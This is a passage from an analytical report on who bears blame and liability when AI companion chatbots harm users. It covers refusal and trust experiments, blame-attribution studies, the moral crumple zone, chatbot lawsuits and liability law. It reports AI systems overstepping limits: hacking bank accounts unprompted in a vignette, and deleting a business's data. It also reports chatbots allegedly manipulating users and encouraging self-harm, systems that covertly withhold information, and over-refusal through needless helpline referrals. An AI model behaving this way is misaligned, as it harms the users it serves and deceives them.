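Zheng and colleagues recommend these vague answers, which they call partial compliance. Such an answer looks cooperative but leaves out information without telling the user. This may seem tactful in a single exchange, but a user who discovers after several months that the app has been leaving things out has good reason to doubt its other vague answers too. An experiment with single exchanges cannot detect this later mistrust.

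Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react to repeated refusals. They showed 599 people answers to 18 factual questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, some true and some false. Depending on their group, participants also saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a brief reason, such as conflicting information. People recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. The table gives their average satisfaction with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

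| | No reason given | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two refusals in 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 (not a statistically significant increase) |

Giving a reason therefore helped only when refusals were rare. But people rated the system's answers as equally accurate however often it refused. This counts against the idea that every refusal starts a spiral, at least in sessions that typically lasted about 17 minutes. These refusals also implied a limit in the system's knowledge, whereas a user may take a helpline number personally because it implies something about him. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on mental health support in which people experienced refusal as part of a relationship rather than as a single safety event.

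Neither experiment measured what people would withhold the next time. Long-term users of AI companions have told interviewers that they hid their companions from other people, which is different from hiding things from the companion.

### How a guarded user gets a worse system

Users' caution can in turn worsen the system's performance. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes this loop in software that transcribes speech. People whose speech the software handles badly stop using it, so its developers receive fewer corrections and less representative recordings. The software then performs worse for those groups, who trust it even less. The paper argues that this loop exists but does not measure it. The argument is plausible for any system that learns from its users, and it implies that mistrust among some speakers could worsen the service for others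 who never complained.

In a companion app, the loop could work through the safety filter even if the model learned nothing from users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 10,000 messages a month that mention a dark thought, and that 100 of these come from people in danger. The deployer requires the filter to catch 90 of the 100. If users explain themselves, it can do this while flagging 5% of the other messages. If they leave out the context, messages from people in danger look more like the rest, and the filter has to flag 20% of the others to catch 90.

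| | Users explain themselves | Users leave out context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages from people in danger that get a helpline number | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other messages that get one | 495 of 9,900 | 1,980 of 9,900 |
| Share of helpline numbers that go to someone in danger | 15% | 4% |

Users now receive four times as many needless helpline numbers, which gives them more reason to be guarded. Nobody in this example is careless. The deployer is protecting the same number of people as before, and the users are avoiding a reply that is nearly always wrong for them. Researchers would need to measure how much accuracy a real filter loses when users hold back.

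Ahmed and colleagues present a taxonomy of cascading failures, drawn from research in medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. They sort the risks into six groups, including misplaced trust, mental overload and unclear accountability, and argue that one can set off another. They also argue that fixing one problem in isolation can worsen another. For example, detailed explanations meant to build trust can overload people, who then take mental shortcuts.

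Most of the cascades that Ahmed and colleagues describe end with people relying too much on the machine, because they are tired and accept whatever it produces. The taxonomy therefore supports the general idea that these failures feed one another more than the specific idea that mistrust spirals. The researchers also acknowledge that the strength and direction of the links are largely untested.

### When distrust is justified

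Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, define healthy distrust as a justified, careful stance towards a particular use of AI. Their example is a system that estimates people's future risk of illness. An insurer that uses it to set premiums profits from overestimating risks, so customers have good reason to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, and improving the algorithm would not remove that reason.

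By this standard, the man could reasonably distrust a companion app that earns money from the evenings he spends on it, even if its replies are kind. That distrust might have kept him from becoming dependent on it. Paaßen and colleagues hold that people can trust and distrust the same system at once, so he could also trust the app to cheer him up while distrusting its advice about his friends.

Distrust is healthy only if it rests on something the person has reason to trust, such as their own experience or reliable reporting. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that people are right to withhold trust from a system with a poor record, repeated biases or undisclosed training data. For many current uses of AI, Paaßen and colleagues accept the risk that too much caution will keep people from using systems that would help them, because past cases of discrimination and surveillance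 justify taking time to decide. They also concede that many people lack the knowledge to judge when distrust is justified, or have to use a system they distrust because an employer or welfare office requires it.

Mistrust is harmful when it keeps someone from getting help they would have wanted if they had understood the system. One test is whether the user would still hold back after learning how the filter works, how often it is wrong and what the company does with the messages. If so, the company should change the system instead of trying to reassure the user. Someone outside the company should make this judgment, because the company has an interest in the answer.

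Distrust can be both justified and harmful. People are right to doubt a voice system that misinterprets their dialect, but they still lose whatever help a better system would have given them.

### Evidence that would show the whole loop

No published study appears to have followed a mistrust spiral from beginning to end. To do so, researchers would have to observe the same users for months and record the errors, refusals and warnings each user received, how much context they gave when similar subjects came up again, and how well the system served them afterwards. They would also need the dates on which the company changed its rules. They could then test whether each side's caution predicts the other's, using the kind of two-way model that Mehta and colleagues applied to delusions.

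Records alone could not rule out a common cause, such as a worsening life that leads someone both to trigger more warnings and to write less. It would be wrong to add false alarms on purpose, but a company could remove some for a randomly chosen group. It could do this by having the system ask a question before it refuses, as Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* Someone who asks about exciting uses for fertiliser may be planning a garden, and the system could check before giving a stock reply about explosives. If users who got such questions were more open a month later, and got better replies as a result, that would be good evidence for one direction of the loop. To test the other direction, the company could keep its rules fixed for some users while tightening them as usual for others.

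The study would also have to contact people who had stopped using the system. Unlike dependent users, who supply more data as their problem grows, mistrustful users supply less. A company that studies only its active users will therefore miss the worst cases of mistrust.

### Responsibility for help that never came

Responsibility is harder to place here than for dependency, because each side's caution can be reasonable given the other's. A careful user who had learned that speaking frankly gets them a helpline number might also hold back, and a careful deployer that received vague messages about dark thoughts might also choose a strict filter. The spiral could therefore continue if only one of them were replaced. Unlike in the case of the misread message, where neither side had a better choice, both sides in a mistrust spiral could do better by becoming more open together, but whichever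 goes first takes a risk.

The harm also often comes from something that did not happen. Suppose the man stops mentioning his dark thoughts and, on a bad night, writes nothing. To hold anyone responsible, an investigator would have to show that the man would have written if the earlier replies had been different, that the app would have responded well, and that the response would have helped. The logs contain no harmful message to start from, and he chose not to write.

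The deployer can still do more than the man can. It can count how often people who are in no danger are given a helpline number, and check whether they write less afterwards. It can also test a gentler response with a small group of users before offering it to everyone. The man can only find out whether the filter has changed by being frank again and risking another helpline number.

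## Experiments and incident records: whom people blame

Jurors, journalists and company spokespeople have to assign blame even though philosophers haven't agreed on the conditions for it. Rules based on fault depend on these judgements. If a jury blames someone who could have done little to prevent a harm, the wrong party pays, and the people who could change the design have less reason to change it. Psychologists have used invented cases to study how people assign blame, and other researchers have studied what happened after real accidents.

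### The same act by a person and by an AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American adults. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. They rated how far each caused the losses, how blameworthy each was and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI.

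In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI average ratings of 80 for cause and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for Brown. The second, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to hack the bank, people blamed him far more than the AI (87 against 47), even though the AI carried out the theft. When the AI chose the method, they blamed it more than Brown (74 against 50). Letting the AI also choose its goal made almost no further difference.

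The third experiment had another 160 participants and swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table compares the average ratings for each role when a human filled it and when an AI did.

| What the party did | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | Cause 82, blame 87 | Cause 56, blame 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as instructed | Cause 84, blame 87 | Cause 62, blame 47 |
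| Only asked the other to make money | Cause 51, blame 50 | Cause 27, blame 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts and did it | Cause 93, blame 94 | Cause 80, blame 74 |

People judged the human more causal and more blameworthy in every row. Each row combines ratings from the second and third experiments, and the participants in the third were about seven years older on average. Age is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the human ratings come from the younger group in two rows and from the older group in the other two. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a person can refuse an order to rob a bank and an AI system is not a moral agent.

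The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had never run the tests. Participants rated the developer about equally harshly in both versions. This suggests that a deployer may not escape blame by saying it never looked at its usage records, although the comparison is imperfect because Brown's instructions also differed between the versions. Adding the developer hardly changed the ratings of the AI, but it lowered Brown's, especially when he had only asked for money. People seem more willing to excuse a user once they know what the company did.

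In the fifth experiment's story, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the average blame assigned to Brown fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. The experiment did not test whether a company would also look less blameworthy if it described its product as a collection of parts.

### Human and AI therapists

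Nobody in the companion case commits an obvious wrong like a bank robbery. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) used a story closer to that case in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*. They asked 298 people to read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to either a helpline worker or an AI therapist. A clinician had recommended the service, and its founder had trained the worker or developed the AI. Depending on the version, the worker or AI calmed the patient and guided her through breathing exercises, followed a script, or was uncaring.

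Participants blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one, but how much they blamed the other parties differed between the two versions. When the human therapist was uncaring, participants blamed him much more than his trainer or the clinician. When the therapist was an AI, their blame of the AI, its developer and the clinician did not differ significantly, however caring the AI was. They also blamed the three parties more overall in the AI version. Qiao and colleagues suggest that people see a developer as more closely connected to what an AI does than a trainer is to what an employee does. This does not explain why participants blamed the clinician so much when the clinician had only recommended the service.

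The researchers did not ask people to score the patient's blame, because the subject was so sensitive. But some participants mentioned her own actions when explaining their ratings, in 24% of explanations when the therapist was caring, 10% when it followed a script and 4% when it was uncaring. A companion app is nearly always kind, so people judging the man's case might also see his own actions as a cause. But the caring therapist also gave sensible help, whereas the app agreed that he should stay at home.

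### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't make an AI system pay, so if jurors assign it part of the blame, someone else has to bear that share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI agent deleting a business's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

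About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them each started by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were very different.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim and user together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | 53% |
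| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | 70% |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second divided it roughly in proportion to the fault each party already had. The third blamed the deployer less than before. Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 judgements, and in 71 of those (73%) they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. In some of those 71, they only divided the share in proportion, as the second juror did. In 26 of 95 judgements (27%), the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional share.

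In the companion case, the man is both the victim and the user, so he would bear the combined share in the last column. If a court reduced his compensation by his share of the fault, he would recover 55% of his loss under the first juror's answer and 30% under the third's. The study's cases kept the two roles separate, so real jurors might treat a person in both roles differently.

The third juror is wrong only if the deployer should answer for what its AI does, and Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to that view. But that view is hard to avoid in the companion case, because the man neither trained nor configured the chatbot.

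The study also suggests that jurors are fairly good at blaming people who could have prevented a harm. Participants said whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random.

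### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a common way for blame to reach the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer stopped giving stall warnings, so the warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. American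 headlines nevertheless focused on the pilots.

The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the rules left nobody else to blame. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident results from how the two interact, the autopilot has met its standard and the pilot appears to be the only part that failed.

Elish suggests that people outside a system can end up in the same position. Many accidents in Google's self-driving car tests were rear-end collisions, and the company publicly attributed nearly all its accidents to human drivers. The cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. If so, the drivers were blamed for accidents that came from a misunderstanding between driver and car.

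*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold someone more responsible for a bad outcome if that person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility for what happens later. But Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used AI assistants to chat with each other blamed the AI when communication broke down, and so kept their trust in each other.

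### Can a user or a parent be a crumple zone?

Like Elish's operators, a dependent user has more control on paper than in practice. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, no instrument directly showed operators the level of the cooling water. Similarly, nothing showed the man that his hours on the app were rising. He could always close the app, but closing it became harder each month. Blaming him for all of his isolation would put him in a moral crumple zone. Unlike most operators, he would also take the blame for harm to himself.

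Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the accidents became public only after investigators had found a software fault, and newspapers blamed the computer. A man who slowly loses touch with his friends is unlikely to make the news.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company's legal response, quoted by Futurism, attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer, quoted by Carrier Management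 (2025), replied that he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's response explains the harm mainly by the conduct of the nearest human, the user, but defendants routinely dispute causation, so the filing does not prove that the blame is misplaced.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) finds that Character.AI users disagree about who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), some users blame the platform when a companion changes or disappears but remain fond of the companion. Such users may complain sooner about losing a companion than about having become dependent on it.

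A parent fits Elish's idea better than a user does, because parents are supposed to supervise. They are like the safety driver in the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the driver, who had been looking down. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an instant, and a parent may not see a child's chats at all.

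*I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of children's companion robots, finds that the public expects parents to be the ultimate gatekeepers and to manage a child's attachment. People without children criticised the decision to buy the robot, while parents talked about how hard it was to manage the relationship afterwards. Parents often decide whether a child has such a product and can fairly be held responsible for that decision, but they have few proven ways to control what happens next. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and young people and found that researchers had only proposed protections against most of the risks, and had built few of them and tested even fewer.

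### After recorded incidents

Experiments show whom people blame when a story lists everyone involved. To see who takes responsibility for real failures, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. Editors had tagged 48 of these incidents as having received a response.

| Who was behind the incident | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
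| --- | --- | --- |
| The same organisation developed and deployed the AI | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9% | 29% |

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Most of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, and the responses to them came from victims, schools and lawmakers demanding action. Only five responses in the database were official statements that a developer or deployer volunteered. When companies answered journalists or regulators, they often blamed someone else. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

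The records also contain evidence against the crumple zone idea. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, journalists asked why the company could sell an unfinished system and did not blame the driver. Richards and colleagues noticed this pattern in crashes involving emergency vehicles, which suggests that repeated, similar accidents can draw attention to the manufacturer.

The database depends on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, so it is not a representative sample. The researchers warn that it probably leaves out harms that nobody has yet described clearly. A dependency spiral doesn't happen on a particular date, so it is easy to leave out of a list of incidents.

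### What these patterns predict

These findings don't show who is responsible for the man's isolation, since most people can be wrong about blame. They are more useful for predicting where rules based on fault will go wrong. One likely mistake is blaming the user when the company's decisions aren't visible. A jury that read only the chat logs would see just the man and the machine, and could hold only the man at fault. Evidence about how the developer trained the model, or what was in the deployer's records, might change the jury's view, as adding a developer did for Henry Brown.

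Juries could also be too hard on professionals. The therapist study implies that if the man's doctor had suggested the app, people might blame the doctor about as much as the developer, although the doctor could not have changed the memory feature.

These predictions come from people who read short stories on their own and had no money at stake. Real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, which might correct some errors. A court could also ask jurors what each party was obliged and able to prevent before asking for percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked all their participants similar questions, so their experiment cannot show whether these questions make verdicts fairer.

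## Court cases and statutes: who pays

After a jury assigns percentages of fault, legal rules determine who pays, and different rules can put the loss on different people even when everyone agrees on the facts. Most chatbot lawsuits so far concern users who died or lost touch with reality, so courts are developing these rules in cases of far more severe harm than the man's isolation.

### Negligence and design defects

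To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. The claim resembles the replacement test because the man would have to show that a careful deployer would have noticed his rising hours, and that he would then have kept his friends.

A design defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many American states, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some courts instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Lawyers call this strict liability because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but comparing designs raises many of the same questions about what the company could have foreseen and afforded.

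Design claims suit harms from interactions because a court can directly examine how a product structures the interaction. The man could compare his app with one that forgot his complaints after a week, or one that showed him he was spending more and more hours on it. He would not have to prove that anyone did something wrong on a particular evening.

Both kinds of claim also require proximate cause, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. If the app talks the man out of a dinner and a lorry crashes into his house that evening, the app is a cause of his injuries but not a proximate one. Losing touch with friends is much closer to the kind of harm that makes it risky for a companion app to encourage people to stay in. The deployer could argue that the man's friends broke the chain of causation when they stopped calling. The man could reply that friends predictably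 give up on someone who always cancels.

The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that courts can judge foreseeability by the general kind of harm, as Voinea and colleagues do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, agrees that this can establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

Under comparative fault, a court reduces the injured person's award by their own share of the blame. California applies this rule however large the share is. In many other states, including Florida, someone who is more than half to blame for their own injury generally recovers nothing. One mock juror gave the victim and the user a combined 70% of the blame. In states like Florida, a man who was both would recover nothing under that split.

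### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose a user loses $1,000,000, and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the user, 30% to the deployer and 50% to the developer. The deployer is insolvent and can pay nothing. Under comparative fault, the user can recover at most $800,000.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole recoverable amount. The user can collect $800,000 from the developer, which can then seek $300,000 from the insolvent deployer but will not get it. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the user collects $500,000. As a compromise, some states divide an insolvent party's share among everyone else in proportion to their fault. The user would then absorb two-sevenths of the missing $300,000 and the developer five-sevenths.

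| Rule | User collects | User bears | Developer bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability | $800,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Several liability | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Insolvent share spread over the others | $714,286 | $285,714 | $714,286 |

Several liability fits the view that people should answer only for their own contribution, which Mu and Najib's shares could help measure. Joint and several liability is closer to Floridi's view that everyone in the network is fully responsible by default. It can seem harsh because a developer with a small share of the fault might have to pay nearly everything. But somebody has to bear the deployer's $300,000. The developer chose to do business with the deployer and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance, while the user could do neither.

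California combines the two rules in cases based on comparative fault. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as suffering. If $200,000 of the user's loss is economic, the developer owes $160,000 of that and half of the remaining $800,000, for a total of $560,000. This matters for companion apps because most of a lonely person's losses are non-economic.

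### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. According to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by the family's lawyers, he used the app compulsively, lost sleep and became isolated, and one character urged him to stay "loyal" to it. The alleged pattern is close to a dependency spiral.

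In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and have rejected product liability claims over violent video games for that reason. Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the absence of any way to exclude indecent content.

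The defendants also argued that they owed Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Judge Conway held that the alleged facts were enough for a duty, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. Voinea and colleagues base moral responsibility on the same two conditions. However, the judge dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally caused Setzer's mother emotional distress, partly because its conduct was not directed at her.

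Judge Conway also addressed a free speech argument, writing only that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Her ruling was narrower than Tech Justice Law's description of it as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech.

Some parts of the companion case are easy to classify as design or ideas. The memory feature is design, and "An evening in sounds restful" expresses an idea. The model's tendency to agree is harder to classify because the developer produced it by training on ratings, but it reaches the man only as words. A belief spiral consists almost entirely of words, so a company may have a better defence against a claim about one than against a claim about dependency.

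No higher court reviewed these rulings. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like this one could give plaintiffs false hope or, conversely, that lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry.

Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* reports. Legal Newsline dates the dismissal order to January 7, 2026. The parties released few details. Both sides preferred a settlement to the risk of a trial, and the settlement contains no finding that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

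### A deployer that cannot pay

Nine months later the company became a real example of the insolvent deployer when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company had by then agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report republished in Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

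Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed both its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By August 2026, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing since January.

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that an investment vehicle had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. It also said that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology. People with unsettled injury claims must compete with other creditors for that money, and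 lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first. A bankruptcy filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company.

An injured user would therefore look for another defendant. Garcia's lawyers accused Google of helping to develop and finance the product, and Judge Conway allowed a claim against Google for aiding and abetting to proceed. But Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability, so a solvent co-defendant there may owe only its own share of the damages. Character Technologies had also moved from building its own models to adapting other developers' openly released models. Such a developer may have no contract with the deployer and earn nothing from the app, which weakens the argument that it should cover the deployer's share.

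### Suits against OpenAI and suits by states

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending cases against the company by June 2026. Stan also reports that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

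Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in October. In one, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT led him over three months of philosophical conversations to see death as freedom. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Their lawyers expect the cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The claims in that proceeding include defective design and negligence in releasing GPT-4o.

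The allegation about Mathias Habib describes something like a belief spiral, and it shows how hard it could be to apply the distinction between design and ideas. OpenAI could argue that a conversation about whether life is suffering consists of ideas that philosophers have discussed for centuries. The family could reply that the product was defective because it continued such a conversation with a 15-year-old for months.

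States have also sued over chatbot harm, starting with Kentucky's case against Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Companies that received the letter would find it hard to claim in a later case that they didn't know about the problem.

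On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The claim against Altman goes beyond treating the company as a group agent. To succeed, Florida would have to connect his own decisions to the harm, much as Thompson wanted to do with individual officials.

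### A guilty user and a negligent platform

In *R v Chail* (2023), an English court considered a user's criminal responsibility after conversations with a chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, pleaded guilty to charges that included an offence under the Treason Act 1842. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had begun to act on homicidal thoughts before then, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

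Prosecutors did not charge the company behind the chatbot, and the court did not have to decide whether the chatbot's design was defective. A company can still be liable in civil court when a user is found guilty of a crime. Criminal courts judge one person's acts and state of mind, while a civil court can divide a loss among several parties.

The social media trials of 2026 are the closest precedent for blaming a product's design. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Her lawyers focused on features that keep people scrolling rather than particular posts. The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so it could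 hold them liable even if other parts of her life contributed.

Later cases have produced fewer findings. *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial* (Free Press Journal) reports that a 15-year-old withdrew one of the next test cases and that more than 3,300 similar suits have been filed in California. *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* (Law360) reports that Meta settled another during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

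| Case | Stage reached | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Preliminary ruling, then settlement | Claims about an app's design can be legally valid |
| *Raine* and other ChatGPT cases | Allegations, which OpenAI disputed in *Raine* | Nothing yet about fault or cause |
| Kentucky and Florida suits | Allegations by states | Nothing yet about fault or cause |
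| *R v Chail* | Guilty plea and sentence | The user's criminal guilt |
| Los Angeles social media trial | Jury verdict | Two companies' negligence towards one user |

No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's design caused a user's dependency or delusion. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots can cite the social media verdict as an example, but they will have to prove causation with their own evidence. Randomised trials have linked warmer chatbot designs to stronger attachment, though not to isolation.

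### New statutes in California and Europe

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out one version of the responsibility gap as a defence. As Yao explains, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift therefore could not defend itself in California simply by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. The maker could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that other people share the fault. The law does not create a new right to compensation.

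The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A European claimant will therefore not have to argue that point, as Garcia did against Character Technologies. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, but a court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault.

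The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. If the man develops depression and a doctor diagnoses it, he may have a claim, but loneliness and the loss of his friends would probably not be enough. American law also limits claims for purely emotional harm, so he may have no legal remedy in Europe or the United States for his isolation, the most important harm in his case.

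Claimants can prove their case more easily under the directive than under ordinary rules. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year. Negligence claims therefore remain under the member states' differing laws.

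### Reading liability from the log

Yao proposes that courts reconstruct responsibility from the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user wrote, what the system replied, which tools it used and how its settings changed. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared activity, in which people acting together have plans that fit together, respond to each other, and know that the others are doing the same. Yao does not think AI systems can share plans in this sense, but users often behave as if they could, so the theory helps locate where apparent cooperation broke down.

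There are three types of interaction in the framework. Yao divides collaborative planning according to whether the human or the AI sets the direction.

| Type of interaction | Example | Legal comparison | Who is likely to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use | A search engine | Ordinary product rules | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, with the user setting the goal | An agent asked to arrange meetings at Davos agrees to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
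| Collaborative planning, with the user following the AI | Lawyers file a brief with court cases that ChatGPT invented | Relying on a professional adviser | The developer if the product hid its uncertainty, or the lawyers if they ignored warnings |
| Autonomous drift | A companion starts encouraging self-harm without any instruction | An employee who abandons the job for purposes of their own | The developer |

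A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole conversation. It would look for a goal the user set and a chain of logged steps connecting that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the harmful step stayed within the system's permissions and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without the user's confirmation.

Yao's example of an AI companion is based on *Garcia* and a related case in Texas. Over a long period of conversation, the companion gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, although the user never asked for this. No chain of steps connects what the user wanted to that content, so Yao classifies it as autonomous drift. The user bears no liability. The developer is strictly liable for a design defect because it built a system that never checked whether the conversation still served the user's goals.

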